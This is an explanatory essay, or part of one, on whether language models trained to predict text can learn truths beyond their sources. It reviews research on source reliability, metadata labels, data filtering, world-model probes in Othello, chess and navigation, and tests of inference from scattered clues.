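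To learn how much weight to give each doctor, the training program combined the predicted opinions of the doctors who had not graded an image and compared the result with the grades from those who had. A doctor's weight therefore increases when their predicted opinions help predict their colleagues' grades. Doctors whose mistakes differ from everyone else's also tend to get more weight, because their opinions improve the average more.

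This works only if the colleagues are mostly right. In the example of five people and ten questions, everyone got seven right. But Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev each agreed with the majority on eight questions, and Eve agreed with it on only six, partly because she alone was right on question 10. Someone who judged reliability by agreement would trust her least. On the three questions about reading, which Eve teaches, each person agreed with the majority twice, so their agreement rates wouldn't show that she got all three right. The method seems to have worked better with the eye doctors, since weighting them brought the network closer to the specialists' verdicts.

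### Learning which text to believe

Most training text doesn't come with a record of who wrote it and how often they were right. But a model might learn to recognize reliable text from its features, much as readers learn to trust an encyclopedia more than an anonymous message board. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) tests whether ordinary training can teach a model to do this.

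They used facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with random strings as aliases. They then fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages.

In the first stage, the model learned from definitions and from questions with answers. A definition consisted of a tag, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tag was one of two random strings, each standing for a source. Definitions with the reliable tag, here "qwerty", always fit the answers, so a question about what xyz did would have the answer "Queen". Definitions with the unreliable tag never fit. For example, one might define abc as Socrates when, according to the answers, abc lived in the UK.

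In the second stage, the model saw definitions of new aliases with the same two tags, but no questions. The researchers then asked it about the new aliases and counted an answer as correct if it fit the definition. A model that ignored the tags would have done equally well on both groups, but Pythia did better on the aliases with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who averaged the results over 20 runs, describe such differences as "small but significant". The gap was wider when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. The second stage gave the model no reason to treat the tags differently, and the model's loss was essentially the same on both kinds of definition.

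The effect first became noticeable at one billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. That may be partly because the test requires facts, such as where Socrates lived, that small models may not know. The researchers also found a weak version of the effect in a much smaller model that they trained from scratch on number puzzles.

The researchers can only partly explain this. After the first stage, training on a definition with the reliable tag changes the model's parameters in a direction more similar to the change that training on the matching questions would make, so learning the definition should also improve the answers. The researchers couldn't establish what causes this similarity.

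The researchers were also puzzled by the results for a third tag, which the model first saw in the second stage. When they asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better with this unfamiliar tag than with the reliable one. When they trained on all the data at once, however, it did better with the reliable tag. The two-stage experiment is therefore better evidence that a model can learn to discount a bad source than that it can learn to favor a good one.

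Learned weighting could matter for myths because it carries over from one set of facts to another. A model might learn from thousands of other claims that medical journals fit well with the rest of its training text. It might then absorb a journal's statement about dyslexia more strongly than a forum post, even if most of the text on that question repeats the forum's claim. Owain Evans suggested something similar about how fine-tuned models combine human answers. But each alias in the second stage had only one definition, so the experiment doesn't show whether one trusted source can outweigh several others that contradict it.

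### Labels on training text

Developers can make sources easier to recognize by labeling them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies to measure how many facts the models could store. The useful eighth of the text described a limited group of people and repeated each fact about them 100 times. The rest was junk biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million people, most of whom never appeared. The junk cut the models' capacity for the useful facts by a factor of 20, compared with training on the useful text alone.

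When the researchers put a special marker at the start of every useful biography, without telling the models what it meant, the loss shrank to a factor of two. With 300 repetitions of each fact, the junk still cut capacity to a third without the marker, but with it the models stored as much as they had from 100 repetitions without junk. Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that adding a website's name to each document would help models identify and prioritize sites rich in knowledge.

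But the useful biographies counted as useful only because they came up repeatedly, and the junk biographies were no less accurate. A website that repeated the same false claims a hundred times would also have counted as useful, so the experiment shows that models can find text worth memorizing, whether or not that text is true.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested the idea on real web pages. For the first 90% of training, each document began with the address of its website, such as en.wikipedia.org. They left the addresses out of the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten tests. The same model trained without addresses averaged 55.7% after the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach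 56.7%. On TruthfulQA, one of the ten tests, the addresses raised the score from 35.2% to 38.5%. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, so a difference of that size on a single test may be partly luck.

Gao and colleagues then replaced each address with a random string, and the average score stayed at 56.7%. Marking which documents came from the same place was therefore enough, even when the marker itself had no meaning. They suggest that the model may learn to prioritize useful sources, or that it may only organize its knowledge better, without learning which sources are good.

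The addresses also affected the finished model's answers. On a test of common-sense knowledge, it got 54.7% right with no address before the question, 60.9% with a trivia website's address, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content. The model had evidently associated the websites with different kinds of answers.

Two later papers with the same first author appear to disagree about labels that rate quality directly. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Adding full web addresses to the training text raised the average over nine tests from 46.7% to 47.8% when the prompt included five worked examples, but by only 0.2 points when it included none. Adding quality scores gave no clear benefit in either case. The team also could not reproduce the gain that Gao and colleagues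 had reported, possibly because it used different training text and test software.

*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) found that more precise scores worked better. The earlier scores were whole numbers, and the dataset contained only pages that scored at least 3 out of 5, so there were only three different labels. Scores in steps of a tenth raised the average to 47.3%. But a model given both the precise score and the address did no better than one without labels.

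These scores measure how educational a page seems. A language model, Llama 3, rated 410,000 web pages from 0 to 5, and a simpler program learned to predict its ratings. A clear, well-organized lesson could score highly even if it included a false statement. The nine tests cover general knowledge, reading and common sense, so they don't show whether using the scores makes a model less likely to repeat myths.

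### Filtering the text before training

Developers more often use quality scores to decide which documents to leave out. Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Data Everywhere*, measured what this achieves. They trained models with two billion parameters on 300 billion tokens at each stage of cleaning and averaged their scores on standard tests:

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
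| Raw text | 57.18% |
| After removing duplicates | 58.93% |
| After filtering for quality as well | 59.50% |

Removing duplicates made the bigger difference. It should also help with truthfulness when several websites copy the same false article, at least if the copies are nearly identical. A thoroughly reworded copy would probably stay in the data.

To filter for quality, the researchers trained a small language model on text they considered good and scored each document by how predictable its wording was to that model. They removed the least predictable documents, whose wording least resembled the good text, along with others that broke simple rules. In separate experiments, they selected web pages whose word patterns matched those of Wikipedia and books. The best version raised the average score from 54.30% to 54.71%. When they also matched pages to two collections of scientific text,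 the score fell to 54.02%, so adding reputable sources to match against can make the results slightly worse.

Parmar and colleagues also trained a program to classify web pages by quality. It was most likely to give high ratings to explanatory and news articles about science and health, and it rated most pages from online communities as low quality. These ratings are a sensible guess about where to find accurate information, but no step checks whether a claim is true. If a filter removes true and false answers about dyslexia at the same rate, the myth's share stays at 76%. True answers would outnumber false ones only if the filter kept them at more than 3.2 times the rate of false ones.

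### Signs of reliability

All of these methods except weighting by author rely on some sign of reliability, such as a tag, an address or a style of writing, and a model may follow the sign even when it is misleading. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this with imperfect tags. When the reliable tag was right for only about half of its aliases, the model ignored the tags and relied on whether a definition fit the answers it had seen. When the tag was right for 95% of them, the model absorbed the reliable tag's false definitions more than the unreliable tag's true ones, even though its training text also contained answers that contradicted those false definitions.

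Gao and colleagues also raised the average score from 56.7% to 57.2% by putting web addresses they had invented to suit their tests, such as factquizmaster.com, before the questions. The effect was helpful here, but the model couldn't have learned how accurate a nonexistent website is, so it must have been responding to the words in the address.

Style can also serve as a sign of reliability. In *Formality is Favored* (2024), Li, Cao and colleagues trained language models on texts that contradicted each other. The models learned faster from formal text and from text with fewer spelling errors, and they favored claims from such text when texts disagreed. The preference was stronger in larger models. Li and colleagues concluded that the models favored these features because they usually appear in text that agrees with the majority. The researchers could create new preferences and remove old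 ones by changing how often text with a given feature agreed with the majority.

This kind of learning doesn't distinguish a true consensus from a false one. It would help with isolated errors in careless writing, because most other text contradicts them, but not with a myth that most people believe. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could make the sources that repeat them look reliable. A website that repeats the dyslexia myth could gain credibility from every other page that repeats it, which could then make the site's other claims more credible too.

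## The argument that predicting text requires modelling the world

Cancelling errors and weighting sources can only select among answers that people have already written. In the example of five people and ten questions, these methods might select Eve's answer to question 10, but they could not supply an answer that all five had missed. A more ambitious argument is that next-token prediction can supply such an answer, because a model that predicts text well enough must learn about the world that produced the text.

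The argument has three premises:

1. The world causes text, together with the people who write it.
2. Beyond some point, a model can lower its loss only by capturing those causes.
3. The loss keeps rewarding better predictions after the model has passed the writers' own ability.

If all three premises hold, the writers' ability doesn't limit what a model could learn from their text. But the premises only describe what lowers the loss. Applying the argument to real models also requires assuming that training lowers the loss far enough, and much of the criticism is about that assumption.

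### The world behind the writer

*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, a short online essay, illustrates the idea with chess. Suppose the training text includes many games between copies of Stockfish, the chess program. A person put the games online, but Stockfish chose the moves, and it plays far better than any person. A model would have to play as well as Stockfish to predict those moves perfectly. The essay suggests thinking of the universe as the author of the internet, with people as the part that types. One reader offered the results sections of scientific papers as another example, since scientists who could predict their results wouldn't need to run the experiments.

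*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, an essay from mid-2026, borrows an example from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors who don't understand a new disease record that a patient who farms bats came in with a cough and later had a fever. To predict the fever in these notes, a language model would need insight into the disease that the doctors didn't need to write them.

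Suppose that half of the coughing patients have handled bats, and that 90% of these develop a fever, compared with 10% of the others. A model that gives every coughing patient a 50% chance of fever has an average loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, on the word that reports whether a patient has a fever. A model that has learned the connection with bats has a loss of about 0.33, even if none of the doctors noticed it.

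Other text depends much less on the facts. People on the forum say that reversed letters are a sign of dyslexia because they have heard others say so. The forum might look the same whether or not the claim were true, so a model can predict it well without modelling dyslexia itself. Teachers' notes on individual children, like the doctors' case histories, depend more on the facts. If the notes mention reversed letters about equally often for children with and without dyslexia, a model has to capture this pattern to predict them well, even if every teacher believes the myth.

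### Text that is harder to predict than to write

Yudkowsky's best-known example in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* is a list that gives each product before its two prime factors. In the entry "8633, 89, 97", the first factor has 24 candidates if the smaller one always comes first. A model that guesses evenly among them has a loss of ln 24, or about 3.2, on that factor, while a model that can factor has a loss near zero. If the list gave the primes first, the model would only need to multiply them to predict the product.

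Yudkowsky uses the list to show that no law limits a predictor to the writer's intelligence, though he doesn't expect language models to factor large numbers. Text can also be hard to predict because a person may spend hours on a passage that the model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token.

A few weeks before Yudkowsky's post, in March 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, whether next-token prediction could only match human performance. Sutskever replied that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to it, including the thoughts, feelings and ideas behind people's behavior. He added that a good enough model could probably work out what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do, even if no such person existed. When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever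 said it would come from the data of regular people. He thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

The loss supports this extrapolation much less than it supports the claim about underlying causes. The imaginary person wrote none of the training text, so no example corrects a bad guess about what they would say. The text does contain ordinary people's ideas of what geniuses say, and the model learns to predict those. A reader of *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* suggested prompting a model with the heading of a thoroughly verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. But so far, any real document with such a heading contains a failed proof, so a good predictor would learn to expect another failed proof.

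Sutskever has since described models' ability to generalize as inadequate. In a second interview with Patel, in November 2025, he said this might help explain why models do better on tests than in real use.

### When the best prediction is a human move

The commenter titotal, replying to Yudkowsky's post, imagined a future model trained on every chess game between people but no games played by computers. It would learn to predict the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, which would take a brilliant understanding of chess. But it would still play like a human, and the chess engine Stockfish would easily beat it.

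Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, replied that many texts state an outcome before describing how it came about. If the game records name the winner before listing the moves, you could tell the model that White wins and let it play White. He thought a good enough predictor would then play at a superhuman level.

A small calculation suggests that this helps less than he hoped. Suppose that in some position, people play the best move 30% of the time and go on to win 60% of those games, while they win 40% of the games in which they play something else. Among the games they win, the share with the best move is

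0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 39%

Naming the winner raises the chance of the best move from 30% to 39%. Such gains add up over a game, and a low temperature would increase them. But as titotal answered, the model would still be matching patterns in human games, a limitation that Stockfish doesn't have.

Factual text doesn't reliably mark which claims are true. The rules of chess determine who won a game, but when someone writes "The correct answer is", the words show only what that person believed.

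The training loss rewards a model for predicting text better than its writer could, but this leads directly to better-than-human answers only when something other than human judgment determined what came next in the text, such as Stockfish's calculations or a patient's fever.

### How far training gets

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky that a text predictor could become much smarter than a person in the limit. But he objected to inferring how smart a predictor is from the difficulty of its task. In the discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he described a version of rock paper scissors in which a player sees an encrypted copy of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which is harder in some sense than proving Fermat's last theorem. A player who ignores the message still wins a third of the time. If a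 trained program also wins 33% of its games, we can't infer anything about how clever it is from the difficulty of perfect play.

Real text predictors are also far from perfect, and the facts people care about have little influence on their loss. Another commenter gave the example of a sentence that begins "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". People care whether the model can supply the country, but the loss counts every token equally, including "capital" after "the". The commenter found it impressive that GPT-4 rivaled people on the small part of the text that matters to them. But this equal weighting also explains why a model might never learn a rare truth. If knowing it lowers the loss by 1 on one token in ten million, the average loss falls by only 0.0000001, and a model with limited capacity gains more from learning more common patterns.

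Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher at Charles University in Prague, gave the most detailed reply. He accepted that predicting internet text doesn't cap a model at human intelligence, but thought that parts of Yudkowsky's reasoning were wrong. Yudkowsky had called it a "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human. Kulveit answered that human brains also predict their sensory inputs, and that doing this perfectly would require understanding everything that can be understood about the universe. The physicists who detected the Higgs boson, for example, needed a predictive model of an enormous number of particle collisions. He argued that people and language models differ in the data they predict, their design and their limited resources, and that the difficulty of a task doesn't show how smart the system attempting it is, just as trying hard to predict winning lottery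 numbers doesn't make people able to do it.

Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that being human is not enough to solve the model's task. According to the later reviews of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he also endorsed a reader's interpretation that practically every task, including calculating the digits of pi, can be done with more than human skill. Kulveit did not dispute that conclusion but still considered the original comparison invalid.

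The version they agree on is true but gives little basis for predicting what models will learn. A calculator can also outdo people at computing digits of pi, but nobody concludes that it will understand dyslexia. Which truths a model learns depends on the text, the model's size and how training proceeds.

### Copying people's reasoning

Christiano also asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would say, or *by* predicting it. He suggested comparing two ways of forecasting how a news story will end. The model can predict the outcome directly, or it can predict what a person would write while reasoning step by step, and use that person's conclusion. If the step-by-step forecasts are better, some of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people use. He expected each method to have advantages, because models have absorbed patterns in the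 news that no person has noticed, and human reasoning is very useful to copy.

The difference matters for truthfulness because a model that has learned directly how events turn out can avoid a mistake that every commentator makes. If it has instead learned to copy the commentators' reasoning, it is likely to repeat the mistake, although it may apply that reasoning to more evidence than any of them has read.

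In 2022, the pseudonymous writer Janus proposed a related idea, that language models are simulators. On this view, training teaches a model the rules by which text unfolds, much as the laws of physics describe how objects move. A prompt sets up a character, such as a forum poster or a neurologist, and the model predicts what that character would write next. Just as the laws of physics can describe a rock without being a rock, the model can produce an ignorant character without sharing that character's ignorance.

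Yudkowsky ended his post by rejecting the words "simulators" and "imitators" and insisting on "predictors". A program that repeatedly samples from a predictor's probabilities produces something like a simulation, so "simulator" and "predictor" are compatible descriptions. Neither specifies how a model arrives at its prediction. It might reproduce something like the writer's thinking, or reach the same words by a process that no person would use.

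### What nobody wrote down

The connection with bats can be found in the doctors' notes only because someone recorded which patients had handled bats. If nobody had asked, no amount of training on the notes would uncover it. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* (Kulveit and Hadshar, 2023) compares people to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only shadows of the real world. In this comparison, a model trained on text is in a second cave, further away, where it can only listen to the prisoners talk.

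Information theory makes the limit precise. If text is a model's only source of information about the world, then

*I*(world; model) ≤ *I*(world; text)

where *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. Two possible worlds that would have led people to write exactly the same text look the same to any model trained on it. Alexa Wilkins's lunch, if nobody had reported it, would be a simple case.

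This soft cap is above the level of any individual writer, because a model can combine observations that no single person has read and notice patterns that their authors missed. But once a model has extracted most of what the text implies, it needs new evidence from the world to go further. Nobody has measured how much undiscovered knowledge existing text contains, so we can't say how far above human level the cap is, though the distance probably varies by subject.

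The problem is most serious when people's beliefs affect what they record. Suppose teachers who believe the dyslexia myth write down reversed letters only for children they already suspect are dyslexic. Their notes will show a strong connection between reversed letters and dyslexia even if none exists. A researcher could test the other children. A model might infer that the notes are biased, since people have written a lot about biased records, but it couldn't measure the bias from the notes.

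Scott Alexander, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, points out that neuroscientists have a similar theory of the brain, called predictive coding, in which the brain develops a model of the world by constantly predicting its next sensory input. On this theory, being trained to predict doesn't prevent understanding. But people can also act to check their predictions, for example by opening a door to see what is behind it. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, concluded that language models at the time lacked this tight loop between acting in the world and perceiving the effects. Developers can change this by giving a model tools or training it on the results of its actions.

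### Words without meanings

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make a more fundamental objection in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They distinguish the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which they define as the relation between that form and what people intend to communicate by it. Because those intentions are about things outside language, they argue, a system trained only on form cannot learn this relation, however much text it is given.

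In their main example, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus that has never seen the islands taps into the cable and learns the patterns in their messages. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the speakers. The octopus manages small talk, but when the other speaker is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it can't help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

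Bender and Koller considered the reply that text sometimes contains clues to its meaning. Computer code online often comes with tests specifying a program's expected output for a given input. They agreed that a system could conceivably learn what the code does from such tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognize and interpret them. They regarded this as giving the system partial access to meaning as well as form. Defenders of text prediction would reply that the loss already rewards a model for working out how the tests relate to the code, as it does for the primes and their product.

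The objection is weaker against truthfulness than against understanding. An octopus that had read enough research could tell the islanders that reversed letters are not a sign of dyslexia. The statement, as the islanders understood it, would be true even if the octopus did not understand it. The octopus's truthfulness would be limited if it failed, as predicted, in situations unlike those in the messages.

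Newer models seem to handle some of those situations better. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* describes asking models how many faces each half has if you cut a cube in half. It reports that an old Llama model answered three, apparently by halving the six faces, and that modern models get it right (the answer is six if the cut is parallel to a face). This is only one question, and modern assistants have had other training, often including images, so their success doesn't show that text alone was enough.

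### Predicting a mistake and making one

Kulveit argued against Yudkowsky that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to reproduce the process that caused it. Suppose a pupil always forgets to carry when multiplying. For 17 × 6, the pupil multiplies 7 by 6 to get 42, writes down the 2, and forgets the 4. The pupil then multiplies 1 by 6 and writes the 6 in front, for an answer of 62. A model trained only on this pupil's homework can predict it perfectly by following the same faulty method, without ever needing the right answer, 102.

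If the training text also includes the teacher's corrections, the model needs both methods, because it should predict 62 where the pupil is writing and 102 where the teacher is. It can then work out the correct answer, but to predict the pupil's text accurately it must still give the wrong one.

The same applies to the forum, where a model that can't tell the writers apart does best by matching their proportions. Suppose a better model can tell from people's earlier posts what they believe. It raises the probability of the false answer to nearly 100% for those who believe the myth and lowers it to nearly zero for everyone else. Its loss falls from 0.55 to almost zero, but across the whole forum it predicts the false answer exactly as often as before.

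The better model may also have learned that the myth is false. This would help it predict any other text that depends on that fact, such as research papers or accurate notes on individual children, though only experiments can show whether real models learn it. Even if a model has learned the truth, the best prediction of what a mistaken person will write stays the same.

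## Tests of whether models infer what no source states

Only experiments can settle whether a real model would find the link between bats and fever in the doctors' notes. Researchers have trained models on text that leaves something out, then checked whether the models could infer it. A success shows more when the people who wrote the text didn't know the answer either. Chess players can see the board without describing it, so a model that infers the position has only matched what they already knew. A model would go beyond its sources if it correctly predicted the result of an experiment nobody had run.

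### Boards that the move lists don't show

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps. A game record lists only the squares where the players put their discs. To find out which discs are black at a given point, you have to replay the game from the start.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on records of 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. They didn't give it the rules or a picture of the board. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The error rate was still only 0.02% when they removed every training game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, so the model hadn't simply memorized games.

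The researchers then looked for a representation of the board inside the model using probes, which are small programs trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. Their best probe misread 1.7% of the squares, compared with about a quarter for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. They also altered the internal activity so that the probe read one disc as the opposite color, to see whether the model's predictions would change to match. The results indicated that the internal board helps determine the model's moves.

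Simpler probes, which can only add up weighted signals, misclassify at least a fifth of the squares on the Othello board. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that these probes work if they are trained to label pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the experiment to seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

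In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a model on 16 million chess games that people had played on Lichess. A probe of the model's internal activations correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network. He then erased a piece from the model's internal board but left the move list unchanged. Before this edit, only 40.5% of the model's moves would have been legal without the piece, mostly because the model often moved that piece. After the edit, 92.0% were legal.

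The model had also inferred how skilled the players were, although its training text didn't include their ratings. A probe could distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. In games that started with 20 random moves, Karvonen strengthened the model's internal signal for skilled play, and its win rate against a weak version of Stockfish rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. He suggests the random opening had led the model to predict the moves of weak players.

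These experiments are good evidence that a model trained to predict text can learn about things the text never describes. They don't show a model learning something its sources didn't know, because the players could see the board and Lichess had their ratings.

### Good directions from a bad map

Making legal moves is a weak test of whether a model tracks the state of a game. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all the columns are full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking earlier moves, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

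"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposed a stricter test. If two different histories lead to the same situation, a model that understands the situation should allow the same continuations after both. The paper applied this test to taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north, east". Some models learned from the shortest routes, others from the shortest routes on slightly altered maps, and others from random routes.

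The model trained on the shortest routes looked excellent at first, finding the shortest route 97% of the time for pairs of places it hadn't seen together. The researchers then compared how it continued after different routes to the same intersection. They also added random detours by sometimes replacing its chosen turn with another legal one, as if a road were closed.

| Routes in the training text | Next turn is legal | Consistency after different routes (1 is perfect) | Legal routes without detours | Legal routes with 1% of turns replaced |
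|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 0.10 | 99% | 69% |
| Shortest on altered maps | nearly 100% | 0.05 | 96% | 52% |
| Random wandering | nearly 100% | 0.50 | 99% | 99% |

In tests by Vafa and colleagues, neither of the models trained on short routes completed any legal routes when half of the turns were detours. The model trained on random wandering did much better, but the street map reconstructed from its routes had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Larger models have this problem too. GPT-4 solved all of the researchers' three-person seating puzzles when the clues fixed the whole arrangement, but scored only 0.21 for consistency when different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible.

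Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, pointed out that a driver with a perfect map can still take a wrong turn after losing track of where the car is. They could read the current intersection from the internal activity of the model trained on random wandering, with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also activated the signal for one intersection and gave the model a turn. For 76.6% of the streets, the other signal that grew most was the one for the correct next intersection.

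So this model did have a good map, but its signal for the current position weakened late in long rides that were still far from their destination. Signals for other intersections could then interfere. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of one test. When Beckmann and colleagues boosted the correct signal, success on a test with frequent detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

Their reply doesn't hold for the two models trained on short routes, where the same method could read only 12.7% of intersections in one and 17.1% in the other. This matters for language models because people's text is more like a set of purposeful trips than random wandering. Vafa and colleagues found a similar difference in Othello, where a model trained on random games passed their tests and one trained on championship games failed.

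But the amount of data differed too. The random Othello games outnumbered the championship games by more than a hundred to one, and the random taxi routes outnumbered the shortest ones by about thirty to one. Karvonen's chess model learned to represent the board accurately from 16 million games played by people, although he didn't apply the consistency test.

### Orbits without gravity

A model can also predict well by learning an accurate pattern rather than the underlying cause. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. It predicted planets' positions in new solar systems almost perfectly (*R*² above 0.9999).

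They then gave it further training to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force between a planet and the sun is proportional to

*m*₁*m*₂/*r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. A model that already used this law to predict orbits should learn the new task easily. Instead its force predictions were poor. The researchers searched for the formula that best described those predictions and got a different one for each of five sets of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all.

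Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the model received its data. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate tokens, so the model had to learn which tokens stood for neighboring places. But Newton's law still didn't emerge when they replaced the tokens with ordinary numbers and made training more robust. A model given the last 100 positions represented the shape of the orbit almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). It had learned something like Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, which doesn't explain why planets move that way.

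When Liu and colleagues limited the model to the last two positions, it represented the forces almost perfectly (0.999). But the model given a longer history predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting an ellipse through many points is less sensitive to noise. Minimizing the loss therefore favored fitting ellipses over representing the forces that explain the motion.

The orbit experiments weaken the premise that a model must eventually capture causes to keep lowering its loss. A model can use the ellipse to predict correctly where a planet will be, but the ellipse doesn't help it answer questions about force. Similarly, a model might predict teachers' notes very well from how teachers usually write them, but answer wrongly when asked what those notes imply about dyslexia. However, the experiments used small models trained only on coordinates, and a model also trained on physics textbooks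 could learn Newton's law from them.

### Putting together facts from different sources

Suppose one writer knows only which country a singer comes from, and another knows only that country's capital. Neither can name the capital of the singer's home country, but a model trained on both writers' text might.

Abreu and colleagues tested this with their fictional facts. Each simulated expert knew one cluster of facts and wrote nothing false, so there were no errors to cancel. The researchers added 80,000 two-step facts for which a single expert knew both steps, to show the model what a two-step question looks like. They then tested a one-billion-parameter model on questions for which one expert knew the first step and a different expert knew the second.

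The model knew almost all of the individual facts but answered only 34% of these questions correctly. Shortcuts, such as always giving the most common answer of the right type, would get about 20% right. Accuracy rose steadily as the researchers added more two-step examples. Wording the individual facts in more varied ways raised accuracy to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues note that writing out the step makes the task easier, because the model only has to recall one expert's fact at a time.

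These questions were designed so that each expert could only guess at the answers, which means the model did beat its best source. But any two of the experts could have matched it by talking to each other. The process is also far from complete, since the model scored only 34% despite having the information it needed to answer nearly every question.

Inferring a fact from thousands of scattered clues is harder. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 further on the distances between well-known cities and places with names like "City 50337". One example gave City 50337's distance from Sydney as 16,900 km. This puts it on a circle around Sydney, and distances from a few other cities narrow its location to a single point, Paris.

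The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 slightly inaccurate distances between known cities and each of five such places. None of the known cities was within 2,000 km of the place, so the model couldn't identify it from a near neighbor. The researchers then asked which city or country it was and what people commonly eat there. The model answered without any distances in its prompt and without writing out any reasoning. It consistently did better than the baseline, which measured how often it would give the same answer when asked about a different place. When asked for distances to faraway cities that it hadn't seen in training, it was off by an average of 283 km.

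In another of their tasks, the model received the results of individual flips of made-up coins, such as one that landed heads 70% of the time, and then had to estimate how likely heads was. No document gave this figure, just as no single teacher's note would include how often children with dyslexia reverse their letters. Models could identify whether a coin was biased, which required combining more than 100 examples.

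In a third task, GPT-3.5 was trained on inputs and outputs of unnamed mathematical functions. It could often write down a function's definition, but failed to learn some of the functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both models. GPT-3.5 did worse when they put up to 200 of the documents in its prompt instead of training it on them, which suggests that it made the inferences during training.

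Treutlein and colleagues describe this ability as unreliable and leave open how much it matters in practice. Their extra training consisted almost entirely of relevant clues, while in ordinary text millions of unrelated words might separate one clue about dyslexia from the next. The clues were also accurate, apart from some added noise. No single document identified City 50337 as Paris, so the model's answer went beyond what any one source contained. But anyone with all of the distances and a globe could have found the answer, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can infer something a diligent reader would miss.

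### Results the models had not read

In all of these experiments, the test designers already knew the answers. A model would provide stronger evidence if it could predict findings published only after it was trained.

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo et al., 2024) introduces a test of this kind called BrainBench. Each question pairs the summary of a recent *Journal of Neuroscience* paper with a version altered to give a different result. The papers cover five areas, from behavior to the biology of disease. Human experts picked the version they thought was real and rated their own confidence and expertise. For language models, the version whose text the model predicted better counted as its choice.

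The models did better than the experts. BrainGPT, a model further trained on neuroscience papers, did better still. The models were also more likely to be right when the two versions differed more in how surprising they were. Luo and colleagues suggest that models can combine more noisy but related findings than any person could read.

The result counts as prediction only if the answers weren't in the models' training data. Scientists often post a draft or give a talk months before a journal publishes the paper, so a recent publication date doesn't rule this out. Researchers can look for signs of memorization, for example by checking whether a summary is much more predictable to a model than its complexity would suggest. A reworded account of the same finding would be harder to detect.

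A later study, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), makes the models' success harder to interpret. Models trained on scientific text with its order reversed did about as well on BrainBench as models trained on normal text, so choosing correctly doesn't require reading an argument from beginning to end as a person would. The models might be using knowledge of how neuroscience findings fit together, or detecting subtler differences between real summaries and altered ones. Because the study used the same questions, it can't rule out a flaw in how the researchers wrote them.

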